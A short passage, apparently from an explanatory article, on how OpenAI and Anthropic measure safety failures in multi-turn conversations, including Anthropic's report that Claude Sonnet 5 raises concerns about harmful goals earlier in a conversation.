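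Several of OpenAI's other tests also use conversations chosen for their difficulty, and OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. These rates are like the 5% in the bad-state example, and a reader would need to know how often such conversations occur to turn them into a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

Anthropic tests single messages and longer conversations separately. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 introduces a set of multi-turn conversations about elections. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses in these conversations than Opus 4.8, and that the two models behaved similarly on other multi-turn tests. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 on multi-turn tests.

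Comparisons between models do not show how risk changes during a conversation, but one finding about Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer. Anthropic reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a harmful goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what something is for before starting to make it. A test that scored only the final reply could miss this difference, even though an early question might keep the conversation from reaching a dangerous state.
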